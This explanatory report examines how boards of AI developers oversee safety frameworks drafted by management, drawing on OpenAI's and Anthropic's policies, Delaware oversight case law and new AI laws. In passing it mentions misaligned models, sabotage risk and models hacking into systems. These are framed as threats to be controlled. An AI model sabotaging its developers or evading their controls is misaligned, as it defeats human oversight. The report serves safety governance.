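# Board oversight of AI safety frameworks drafted by management

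## Safety frameworks, boards and the people who write the rules

A safety framework is an AI developer's written policy on which model abilities could lead to severe harm, how it tests for them, and what protections it must have in place before it trains a model further or releases it. Two of the best known are the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Their first versions date from September and December 2023, respectively. Both companies adopted these policies voluntarily and address their legal duties in separate documents. When OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to cover Californian and European rules, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

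The board of directors, which holds final authority over a company, is answerable for its AI safety framework but rarely drafts it. Managers and safety specialists write it, and they usually understand the technology better than the directors do.

### What a framework contains

OpenAI's framework tracks three categories of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research itself. A danger must pass five tests before OpenAI will track it. There must be a plausible causal path from the model to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the relevant ability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must be something that people could not cause at the same scale or cost with older tools (OpenAI suggests those of 2021 as the baseline).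 And it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. The choice of categories matters because the thresholds and safeguards described below apply only to tracked ones. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list, saying it did not meet these criteria, and moved it to other company policies.

Each category has capability thresholds, which describe in words what a model can do. Test scores serve only as evidence that a model has reached one. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes OpenAI's two levels. A High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical capability could open unprecedented ones.

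| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | Automate whole cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | Apply strict security controls; guard against misuse before outside release; guard against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use; support better cyberdefence |
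| Critical | With tools but no human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal alone | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |

(A misaligned model is one that acts on aims its developers did not intend.)

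In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet worked out what protection would be adequate for models at the Critical level. Its framework therefore required a halt to development at that level until a standard was defined, though OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached it. Whoever writes that standard has a large say in when a halt ends.

The last part of a framework is a procedure for making decisions. OpenAI's begins with automated tests. For each test, the company sets in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report. A group of managers reads it and judges, on all the evidence and not just the scores, whether the model has crossed the threshold, has not crossed it, or needs deeper study. If the model has crossed it, staff prepare a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could happen,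 the protection against each, how well each protection works, and the remaining risk. The managers can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

Anthropic's policy sets four thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research in key fields. For each, it lists Anthropic's own plans and what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, but Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report that assesses the dangers of its models and whether the benefits justify them. For future models, the policy mostly describes the kind of safety argument a developer should be able to make, because Anthropic has found fixed lists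 of controls too rigid. Such a standard is easier to keep up to date than a list, but harder for an outsider to check.

### Boards, committees and management

In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the directors, the directors appoint the chief executive, and the chief executive runs the business through other managers. The board approves strategy and large commitments, monitors management's performance, and can replace the chief executive. Most directors do this part-time, in a handful of scheduled meetings a year. Boards form committees of a few directors to study subjects such as the accounts, pay or risk in more depth and report back to the rest. A committee of managers, however senior, is part of management, not the board. At AI companies, the two kinds of committee have similar names, so they are easy to confuse.

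OpenAI has both a board committee and a management group for safety. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI's business. It oversees safety decisions and can demand reports from management. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) consists of managers who read the Capabilities and Safeguards Reports and advise OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or a designee).

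At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is the staff member responsible for carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is outside management. When the economist Ben Bernanke joined the trust, Anthropic (2026) said that its trustees hold no equity in the company and are independent of its managers and investors. A special class of shares will let the trust elect a majority of Anthropic's board, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a report on the company's filing for a public share sale in October 2026.

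That filing also disclosed a safety and risk committee of the board, whose members at the time were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan also has Novartis to run, and nobody would expect him to write tests for chemical weapons knowledge himself.

Directors leave the drafting to specialists because specialists have the expertise and because the frameworks change quickly. Anthropic brought five versions of its policy into force between 24 February and 8 July 2026. It had dropped the idea of having its board approve evaluations in advance in October 2024, because its most accurate tests changed too often for that to be practical. Drafters also work with evidence that directors tend to see only in summary, such as raw test results and the details of security systems.

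These are good reasons for directors not to design tests, but they apply less to a framework's large choices, such as which harms count, how much risk the company will accept and who may grant an exception. Those choices change more slowly, and they depend in large part on judgments about values and commercial pressure, on which a safety engineer has no special authority.

### Text, interpretation and decision

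When a board says it oversees its company's safety framework, it may mean that it oversees the text in force, the judgment of what that text requires for a particular model, or the decision to train the model further or release it. A board can oversee one of these strictly and the others not at all.

Changes to a safety framework's text can matter even when the models have not changed. Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026 is the clearest case. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the earlier policy required the company to stop training past a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety. Anthropic now commits to delaying in narrower circumstances, for instance when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and says it would strongly consider a pause in others. It argues that if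 one developer stops alone, its least careful rivals may set the pace. Anyone who reviews a release after February 2026 must apply a different standard, and a board that looked only at individual releases would have missed the change.

Interpretation is harder to see from outside, because the words stay the same. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, the company disclosed that a few days of results on an upcoming model called Astra, together with expert assessments, had led it to conclude the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability. The table above has an instruction for a model that reaches Critical, but none for a model that might have reached it. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI treated the finding as preliminary, did not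 yet classify the model as Critical, and paused activities with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. This response was cautious, but narrower than a halt to all development. Somebody at OpenAI had to interpret the framework quickly to decide whether it called for a full halt. Later that month, The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company said it was also rewriting the framework, as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it.

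Anthropic had faced a similar doubt in February and resolved it the other way. Its policy at the time required a written case on misalignment once a model crossed a threshold for AI research. Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but conceded that the threshold was becoming hard to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised. Neither company could be confident, and much of the difference between Anthropic's finding and OpenAI's announcement that a model might have reached a threshold comes from how each chose to treat doubt.

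Disputes over what a framework means sometimes lead a company to revise it. Anthropic's current threshold for automated research depends partly on whether AI has doubled the rate of progress. Readers of the February version pointed out that this could mean twice the progress in AI capabilities or twice the productivity of researchers, and the second need not produce the first. In April Anthropic specified that it meant progress in capabilities. In its example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain in effective scale. At double the rate, a year would bring two ninefold gains, or about eighty-one-fold. In July Anthropic added that the threshold is not met if AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes, leaving the overall rate of progress unchanged.

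It can be unclear whether a change amends a policy or only interprets it. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that its staff had replaced the tests named in its policy for autonomous abilities, although one reading of an ambiguous clause would have required them to amend the policy first. Anthropic thought the new tests were better, and they may well have been. But where amendments go to the board and interpretations do not, whoever interprets the policy also decides whether the directors hear about the change. Vaguer wording has a similar effect. When a company replaces named tests and lists of controls with a requirement for a convincing argument, its board may decide less than it did before, even if it still approves every word of the policy.

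The decision to train or release a model is separate from the finding about whether it has crossed a threshold. A company may release a model that has crossed one if the safeguards are good enough, and it does not have to go ahead with a model that hasn't. At OpenAI, leadership can accept the risk that remains after safeguards, while at Anthropic somebody has to weigh that risk against the benefits. Each model also involves more than one such decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public. OpenAI wrote there that the SAG may review its determinations and the SSC may oversee them, which leaves open how often either does. A board that looks only at public launches gets involved after employees have begun to use the model for practical work.

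### The people whom the rules constrain

Strict rules on training and release cost a developer time and money, and the people who bear that pressure are mostly the people who write the rules or supervise those who do. Anthropic's chief executive and RSO propose changes to its policy. At OpenAI the SAG reviews proposed changes and sends a recommendation to leadership, and leadership appoints the SAG's members, for one-year terms, as well as its chair. (Both boards have powers over the result, which differ in ways that matter later.)

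None of this requires bad faith. A manager who believes that a pause would only help a careless rival will draft a flexible clause where an outsider might have wanted a firm one, and can give good reasons for it. Anthropic acknowledges in its own policy that mitigating risk can conflict with immediate competitive and commercial priorities. It is also hard to see who else could write a competent first draft, since few outsiders know the models and security systems well enough.

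The difficulty grows when the same people draft the policy, interpret it and make decisions under it. The RSO's listed duties include proposing updates to the policy, making judgment calls on what it means, and approving decisions on development and deployment. The chief executive shares in proposing updates and approving decisions. Anthropic's directors receive the internal feedback on each Risk Report along with the report itself, so they can see where colleagues disagreed. But the proposed rule, its interpretation and the decision made under it can all come to them from the same two people.

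## Delegation and abdication in company law

Company law has long dealt with directors who depend on the people they supervise. For OpenAI and Anthropic the relevant law is Delaware's, since Anthropic, OpenAI's business and the foundation that controls it are all Delaware corporations. A board delegates when it gives a task or decision to somebody else but can still take it back and keeps checking the work. Delaware judges let directors delegate very widely, but they object to abdication, which occurs when a board signs away its power to overrule its managers, or keeps that power but makes no effort to find out what the managers are doing.

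From these rules one can build an argument that a board answers for a safety framework it did not write:

1. The board holds the legal authority over the company's business, including its policy on dangerous models.
2. It may give the work to others and rely on what they report.
3. It may not sign away its power over that work, or stop supervising it.
4. So the board answers for the framework, whoever drafted it.

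The premises are mostly true, but the conclusion is weaker than it seems, because directors can be responsible for something in principle and still face very little risk that a court will hold them liable.

### What the board holds and what it may hand over

The board's authority comes from the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, part of the state's General Corporation Law. Under subsection (a), a corporation's business and affairs are "managed by or under the direction of a board of directors". The words "under the direction of" allow directors to let executives run the company. *The Delaware Way*, an official state guide, describes the directors' duty as managing the company or overseeing its management. It also explains the business judgment rule, under which courts defer to the decisions of directors who act loyally and carefully.

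A safety framework can stop a developer from training or selling its main product, so it is plainly part of the business over which the board has authority. But section 141 does not require directors to approve a framework themselves, and a board does not breach the section by letting the chief executive amend one and hearing about it afterwards.

As an exception, a company's certificate of incorporation, the founding document it files with the state, can give some of the board's powers to other people, who then take on the matching duties. A developer could use this to give outside experts control of its safety framework, and they would be accountable for it much as directors are. A non-profit without shares, such as the OpenAI Foundation, has even more freedom because its certificate can set up a different system of management.

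Subsection (c) lets the board act through committees of one or more members, all of whom must be directors. A committee can exercise all of the board's powers except changing the bylaws and dealing with matters that the law reserves for a shareholder vote. Anthropic's two-person safety and risk committee could therefore approve a framework with the full authority of the board, if the board gave it that power. OpenAI's SAG could not, because its members are managers and have only the authority that the board or the chief executive delegates to them.

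Subsection (e), on reliance, matters most for frameworks that management drafts. It fully protects a director who relies in good faith on the company's records, or on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. Directors may also rely on outside experts if the company chose them with reasonable care and the director reasonably believes the subject is within their expertise. The protection covers reports from people with a personal interest in the outcome, so a director may rely on management's own account of the framework it drafted.

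Delaware law protects directors who rely on reports or experts only if they do so in good faith. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), a dispute over a severance payment at Disney, the Delaware Supreme Court listed ways a plaintiff could defeat a claim of reliance on an expert. These included showing that the directors did not in fact rely on the expert, that they did not do so in good faith, or that the problem was so obvious that missing it was grossly negligent whatever the expert advised. A director who had heard that the safety team disputed a report would find it hard to claim later that she had relied on it in good faith.

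### Signing the power away

The leading test of abdication by contract comes from *Grimes v. Donald*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 1996. DSC Communications, a maker of telephone equipment, had given its chief executive, James Donald, a contract that made him responsible for general management. If he decided in good faith that the board was interfering unreasonably, he could leave and collect a payment. The shareholder who sued put this payment at about $20 million and argued that no board would dare to overrule him at that price.

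The court rejected the claim. Directors may not formally prevent themselves from using their legal powers, but DSC's board could still overrule Donald if it was willing to pay. How much to risk paying was a business judgment. The court also treated an informed decision to delegate as a business judgment. So the question under *Grimes* is whether the board could still step in, even if doing so would be costly or embarrassing.

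A contract that gave a chief executive the final word on every model release, with no way for the board to reverse it, would probably fail this test. To protect safety staff from commercial pressure, people sometimes propose restrictions that the board cannot undo, such as an irrevocable veto for a safety officer. These might fail for the same reason, however good their purpose.

The courts later returned to the question in litigation over Moelis & Company, an investment bank. A 2014 agreement gave its founder and chief executive, Ken Moelis, approval rights over most company decisions, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Controversial Moelis Decision*. In February 2024 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, held that those rights violated section 141(a). Such agreements were common, but Vice Chancellor Laster wrote that statutes prevail over market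 practice. That summer Delaware's legislature amended section 122 of the corporation law to let companies grant shareholders such rights by contract.

On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's judgment because the plaintiff had sued too late, nearly ten years after the agreement. Lateness could defeat the claim only if the challenged provisions were "voidable" rather than "void". *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund* (O'Connell and Lagoumis, 2026) explains that the court treated provisions as at most voidable if the company could have reached the same result by any lawful means. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Ruling in Moelis* (Debevoise, 2026) points out that the court never decided whether the provisions were valid.

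Laster's decision is therefore weak support for a strict rule against abdication. A board may now bind itself to an investor in ways that he had forbidden. But the amendment covers only agreements with shareholders in their role as shareholders, so a contract that puts a manager beyond the board's control still has to meet the test in *Grimes*.

### Keeping the power and not using it

Most boards that fail to supervise have not formally given up any authority. Their duty to supervise is known as the Caremark duty, after a health-care company whose shareholders sued its directors over illegal payments to doctors. Chancellor William Allen described the duty in 1996, and the Delaware Supreme Court adopted it ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter*. Directors breach it if they make no good-faith attempt to set up a system that reports important risks to them, or if they have such a system and consciously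 ignore it or its warnings.

Blue Bell Creameries, which makes almost only ice cream, became the main example of a missing oversight system. In 2015 listeria, a dangerous bacterium, got into its products. Eight adults fell ill and three of them died. Blue Bell recalled everything, shut its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Chief Justice Strine (2019) compared what management knew with what reached the directors. Because there had not yet been a trial, he had to give the plaintiff the benefit of every reasonable inference.

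Management knew that inspectors had found problems at the plants since 2009, including condensation dripping into ice cream cartons, and that there had been five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014. The minutes of board meetings from January to April 2014 contain no mention of listeria. That April an executive told the directors about "a good report" from a Texas environmental agency, and in September he told them that an outside sanitation audit had gone well. The board met on 19 February 2015, six days after Texas health officials had notified the company of listeria in its samples, but did not discuss the listeria. The directors first discussed it on 25 February, two days after a limited recall had begun. In March they passed a resolution of support for the chief executive and left the response to management.

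Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee, no regular time set aside to discuss the subject, and no rule about which safety reports management had to bring to it. The directors pointed in their defence to government inspections, staff manuals, outside audits and management's regular reports on operations. The Court of Chancery accepted this and dismissed the claim, reasoning that the plaintiff was really complaining that the company's controls had worked badly. The Supreme Court disagreed. It held that the inspections and manuals showed at most that management was following routine rules, and that the duty would be meaningless if general reports on operations were enough, since managers at any company give those to the board. Strine called food safety "essential and mission critical" for Blue Bell and let the case go ahead. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2019) took the ruling to mean that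 a board that delegates compliance completely to management may breach its duty of loyalty.

Two years later Boeing, a much larger company, faced the same charge over its 737 MAX. The aircraft's new flight-control software could push its nose down on the reading of a single sensor. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines one crashed in March 2019, killing 157. The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021) reports that in September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed shareholders to pursue the directors under both branches of the duty. The shareholders had plausibly alleged that the board had no system for overseeing safety before the first crash and ignored warnings between the two crashes.

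Boeing's audit committee dealt mainly with financial risk, and the directors heard regularly about production schedules and costs. Zurn could not find a committee responsible for aircraft safety, a regular place for it on the board's agenda, or a rule requiring management to report on it. Boeing had internal safety processes, but they went no higher than management. The board heard about safety when management chose to raise it, and what it heard was mostly favourable.

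The Lion Air crash was a warning, and Zurn faulted the directors' response to it. They accepted management's assurances that the aircraft was safe and treated the crash largely as a public relations problem. In February 2019 they considered their own investigation but postponed it until the regulators had finished. The second crash happened the next month. Zurn also criticized the directors because a leading member of the board, David Calhoun, had publicly described prompt oversight that the board's records did not support. His statements suggested to her that the directors knew what they should have been doing.

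The directors objected in *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification* (Docket Alarm) that Zurn had seen only a partial record at an early stage, and said they remained confident about the full one. The objection has some force because both rulings assessed allegations rather than proof. Both cases settled before trial, Blue Bell's for $60 million and Boeing's for $237.5 million.

Neither board had given up any legal power, and both companies employed people to look after safety, but the managers whose work was in question decided what the directors heard. An AI company's board is in the same position when whoever drafted its framework also chooses which test results to show it. The risk that a model contributes to thousands of deaths seems at least as central to a company that builds powerful models as the risk of listeria is to an ice cream maker, though no Delaware court has yet ruled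 on the point.

### Why directors seldom lose

The duty is a minimum, and Strine repeated the courts' usual warning that few claims in company law are harder to win. A plaintiff has to show bad faith, meaning that directors knowingly failed to do their job. A poor reporting system isn't enough. In *Stone v. Ritter*, a bank had paid $50 million over failures to comply with anti-money-laundering law, but its directors won because they had set up a compliance programme and read periodic reports about it. In a General Motors case in which customers had died, the plaintiffs conceded that a system for reporting risk to the board existed but argued that it should have been better, and the court dismissed their claim.

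By that standard, OpenAI and Anthropic probably could not be accused of having no oversight system. Each has a board committee whose remit includes safety, and Anthropic's directors receive both its Risk Reports and the internal criticism of them. An accusation of ignoring warnings is more likely. OpenAI's August 2026 finding on Astra was the kind of warning that a board cannot safely ignore once it has heard it.

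Courts are also reluctant to hold directors liable under the duty for failing to monitor business risk, the danger that a lawful decision turns out badly. Companies exist partly to take such risks, and judges do not want to second-guess directors' decisions after a loss. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed such a claim against Citigroup's directors, although the bank had lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages. The plaintiffs did not dispute that the bank had controls for monitoring risk.

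SolarWinds, a software company, is a closer parallel for AI developers. Hackers got into its customers' networks through its software. Its board had assigned cybersecurity to committees, which according to the plaintiffs did not report to the full board on the subject for more than two years. In 2022 the Court of Chancery accepted that cybersecurity was critical to the company and that the reporting looked poor, but it dismissed the suit because the plaintiffs had not shown that the directors acted in bad faith or let the company break the law. The Supreme Court affirmed in 2023.

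A developer that released a dangerous model without breaking any law could defend itself in much the same way. Breaking a voluntary framework would often count only as a bad business decision, at least in a suit about oversight. That changes where a statute requires a developer to follow its own published framework, because directors may not knowingly let a company break the law, even when doing so would be profitable.

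### What public benefit status adds, and who can sue

Anthropic and OpenAI Group, which is OpenAI's business, are public benefit corporations. An ordinary Delaware company serves its shareholders first, but section 365 of Delaware's corporation law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct and the public benefit named in its certificate. Directors applying a safety framework may therefore turn down a profitable release for the sake of people outside the company, and a board that never considers those people fails in its duty.

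This balancing duty is hard to enforce. Directors satisfy it if their decision is informed and disinterested, and some person of sound judgment would approve it. The duty gives people outside the company no right to sue. Shareholders can sue if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth. In a private company worth $500 billion, 2% would be $10 billion in shares, so a stock market listing like the one Anthropic has filed for makes it far easier to bring a suit.

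*Caremark* claims have no such threshold, but they belong to the company, so a shareholder who wants to bring one must usually show that the board could not decide impartially whether to sue. In the Blue Bell case, the plaintiff sought to sue the chief executive and another manager, and needed to cast doubt on the impartiality of directors holding eight of fifteen votes. The lower court had counted seven. The Supreme Court added W. J. Rankin, a retired finance chief who owed his career to the chief executive's family. Rankin had once voted to take the chairmanship away from the chief executive, but the court thought it would be much harder for him to decide to sue the man.

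Evidence can be just as hard to get. The Blue Bell plaintiff won largely on board minutes, which he obtained through a shareholder's right to inspect company records. In 2025 Delaware narrowed that right mostly to formal documents such as minutes and the papers given to directors, so a suit over a safety framework would depend heavily on what the board chose to write down. The OpenAI Foundation has no shareholders, so challenges to its directors fall mainly to state attorneys general, who supervise charities.

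### Three boards with the same draft

Suppose management at three AI companies proposes the same revision to a safety framework, replacing a fixed rule for halting training with a promise to "strongly consider" a halt. Each board receives a 60-page draft.

The directors of the first company approve the framework without reading it. They can reverse their vote next week, so they have not abdicated in the *Grimes* sense, although they have in the ordinary sense of the word. But they can't easily claim to have relied on an expert, since they didn't read what the expert gave them. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company after a 20-minute talk, without having read the agreement. Most Delaware companies have since used a change in the law to shield directors from paying damages for carelessness, and a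 single unread document does not prove bad faith. If the board never reads anything about safety, however, a *Caremark* claim becomes plausible.

At the second company the directors read a two-page summary in which the drafter describes the change as a clarification. Section 141(e) protects them if they rely on it without reason to doubt it. Delaware law does not require them to find a second source, though it would be prudent to do so. Directors at Blue Bell and Boeing also received reassuring accounts from managers who had an interest in giving them. Whether this board has delegated or abdicated depends on how easily it could discover that the summary was wrong. The directors are still supervising if the head of security can write to them and they sometimes ask for the underlying documents. If everything reaches them through the drafter, they are supervising only what he decides to show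 them. If they learn that a colleague objected to the word "clarification" and do nothing about it, they also start to lose their legal protection.

The third board reads all 60 pages, questions management for two hours, and dislikes the weaker rule on halting. It then approves the draft because the managers know more about AI. These directors would be the safest of the three in court, because their minutes record an informed decision. Yet management's knowledge of AI does not settle how much risk to accept, and the directors of a public benefit corporation must strike their own balance on that question. They may end up agreeing with management, but if they would have deferred whatever the draft said, management has made the decision despite the board's questions.

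## What AI laws and agreements ask of boards

Delaware law lets directors decide how closely to supervise a safety framework, as long as they do supervise it. None of the main rules written specifically for AI developers appears to require a board to approve its company's framework. The European Union's Code of Practice and the White House Accord, which companies join voluntarily, both provide for oversight by a board committee. The laws of California, New York and Illinois are binding but require very little of directors.

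| Instrument | Must the board approve the framework? | Must it oversee risk management? | What must it receive? | Legal force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code of Practice | No; each company decides who approves | Yes, though another independent body may do so instead | Assurance about whether the company's processes are adequate | A voluntary way to meet binding duties |
| California, SB 53 | No | No | Safety disclosures from staff, at least quarterly | Binding since 1 January 2026 |
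| New York, RAISE Act | No known duty | No known duty | No known duty | Binding from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No | No | Quarterly summaries of staff disclosures | Binding from 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| White House Accord | No | Yes, through an independent committee | Reports from control teams and from internal and external auditors | Voluntary |

### The European Code of Practice

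The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one way to meet those duties. The experts who led the drafting say, in a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*, that the Code is voluntary and that they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies.

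The chapter's eighth commitment, on allocating responsibility, uses the European term "management body" for both the people who run a company and the people who supervise them. The supervisors correspond roughly to a Delaware board, and the executives to the chief executive and other senior managers. A company that signs must allocate four responsibilities. Oversight means supervising the processes for assessing and reducing risk. Ownership means managing the risks themselves and responding to serious incidents. Support and monitoring includes carrying out risk assessments and checking how the owners manage the risks. Assurance means giving the supervisors evidence on whether all of this is adequate.

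Companies may divide these jobs to suit their structure, but the Code describes a model arrangement, and a company that follows it is presumed to have complied. In that arrangement, a committee of the supervisory body, such as a risk or audit committee, is responsible for oversight. The executives who lead research and product development own the risks their work creates. Another executive, who must have no responsibility for research or products, handles monitoring. A head of internal audit or someone in a similar role provides assurance, with outside help where appropriate.

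This separates the executive who monitors the risks from the executives who build and sell the models, but not from whoever drafts the framework, because the Code never assigns the drafting. One of its sample titles for the monitoring executive is "Vice President, Safety & Security Framework", which suggests that the same person might well write the framework and check whether colleagues follow it. At Anthropic, the chief executive could not fill the monitoring role, because he oversees both research and products. The RSO could, if they had no part in running either.

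The Code is weakest on approval, because it does not require directors to vote on the framework. A company must have "confirmed" its framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, but the glossary defines a confirmed framework as one that has received the approvals required by the company's own governance procedures. If those procedures require only the chief executive's signature, that is enough. The framework must describe how the company decides that an update is confirmed, and the company must send an unredacted copy to the EU's AI Office, which supervises these companies, within five business days of confirmation. The office can therefore find out whether the directors had a vote.

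Companies must also assess their frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think that a framework has become inadequate or that staff are not following it. The assessment must list each departure from the framework, with the reasons, and consider whether the framework will suit the models the company expects to build over the next year. The assessment would be very useful to directors, but the Code mentions the supervisory body approving it only as an example of what small and mid-sized companies might do instead of having a full audit function. Large companies must give their supervisory body assurance, although the Code does not expressly require them to hand over the assessment.

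The provision on resources is more concrete. Management bodies must oversee whether the people with these responsibilities get enough staff, money, information and computing power. Safety teams need computing power to run their tests, and they compete for it with the teams training new models. A director doesn't need to know how the tests work to ask how much computing power the safety team requested and how much it received.

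Companies can also keep the board out of oversight altogether, because the Code lets "another suitable independent body", such as a council, take the committee's place. The glossary strictly defines "independent external" to rule out any financial, operational or management dependence on the company, but it does not say what makes a council or similar body independent. A developer might set up an advisory council that cannot dismiss anyone and assign oversight to it. Whether the AI Office would accept this depends on how it interprets "suitable".

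### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, places its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in an online collection of AI legislation, shows that these companies must "write, implement, comply with," and publish a framework on ten topics. One topic is how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to release a model or use it extensively internally. Another is the internal governance that makes sure staff carry out the framework. A company could cover that topic by describing either a board committee or a management committee.

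Directors appear only in the law's whistleblower protections. A large developer must give employees who work on the risk of serious safety incidents an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. Employees can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the Act. The company must update the reporting employee monthly on its investigation and share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly. An officer or director accused in a disclosure does not receive that disclosure.

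This modest duty gives directors information that management has not selected, which the boards of Blue Bell and Boeing mostly lacked. A Californian safety engineer can get a warning to the board even if every manager above her thinks it is mistaken. However, the managers she is complaining about may also read her report, unless she accuses them of wrongdoing, and in a small team they may guess who wrote it. Following a lenient framework does not violate the Act, so an employee who thinks the framework is too lenient has to be able to point to a specific and substantial danger.

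New York's RAISE Act now resembles California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Like California, New York requires large developers to publish a framework.

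Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares the laws of Illinois, California and New York. It finds no whistleblower provisions in New York's law, so directors would not receive staff disclosures under it, and it mentions no other duty to the board there. This gap may matter little in practice. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that each law applies to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, so a large developer that sells in New York will almost always have to follow California's rules too.

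Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 7 July 2026, also follows California closely. In the Illinois General Assembly's text, several items in the list of what a framework must cover match California's SB 53 word for word. The requirement for quarterly summaries for officers and directors is also very similar to one in SB 53, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents it as going beyond California's approach. The real addition in Illinois is a compulsory audit. California dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 when it amended SB 53 in ways meant to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee.

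From 2028, each large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI With New Safety Measures Act* (2026) lists the conditions. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied with the Act, describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and it must also send a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

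According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the company does not have to give the report to its directors, though a board that failed to ask for it would look careless. The audit may also put some indirect pressure on boards, because the assessment of internal controls must cover whether the company has designated senior people to carry out its obligations and given them enough power. Latham & Watkins suggests oversight by the board or one of its committees as one of several controls that could help a company show this, but the Act does not require it.

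The audit measures compliance with the Act, and a central part of the Act is the company's duty to follow a framework it wrote itself. If managers commit in the framework to "consider" extra safeguards above some threshold, an auditor can check that they met and kept a record. Latham & Watkins' list of what the audit report must contain does not include an opinion on whether the threshold was in the right place. Directors who want to know whether the framework is strict enough will have to commission a separate assessment.

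### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new term for AI. It is two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

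1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and guard against its hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the people in the first three layers, receives reports from them, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

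The fourth layer is the clearest description in these instruments of what a board committee should do. The committee hears from the managers who run the controls, colleagues who check those managers, and outsiders, so a director can notice when their accounts disagree. It is also responsible for getting problems fixed. But Mascellino mentions no power for the committee to choose the auditor, delay a release or approve a safety framework. The layers deal with controls, so a committee could read every report it is due under the Accord and never see a proposal to raise the threshold at which those controls apply.

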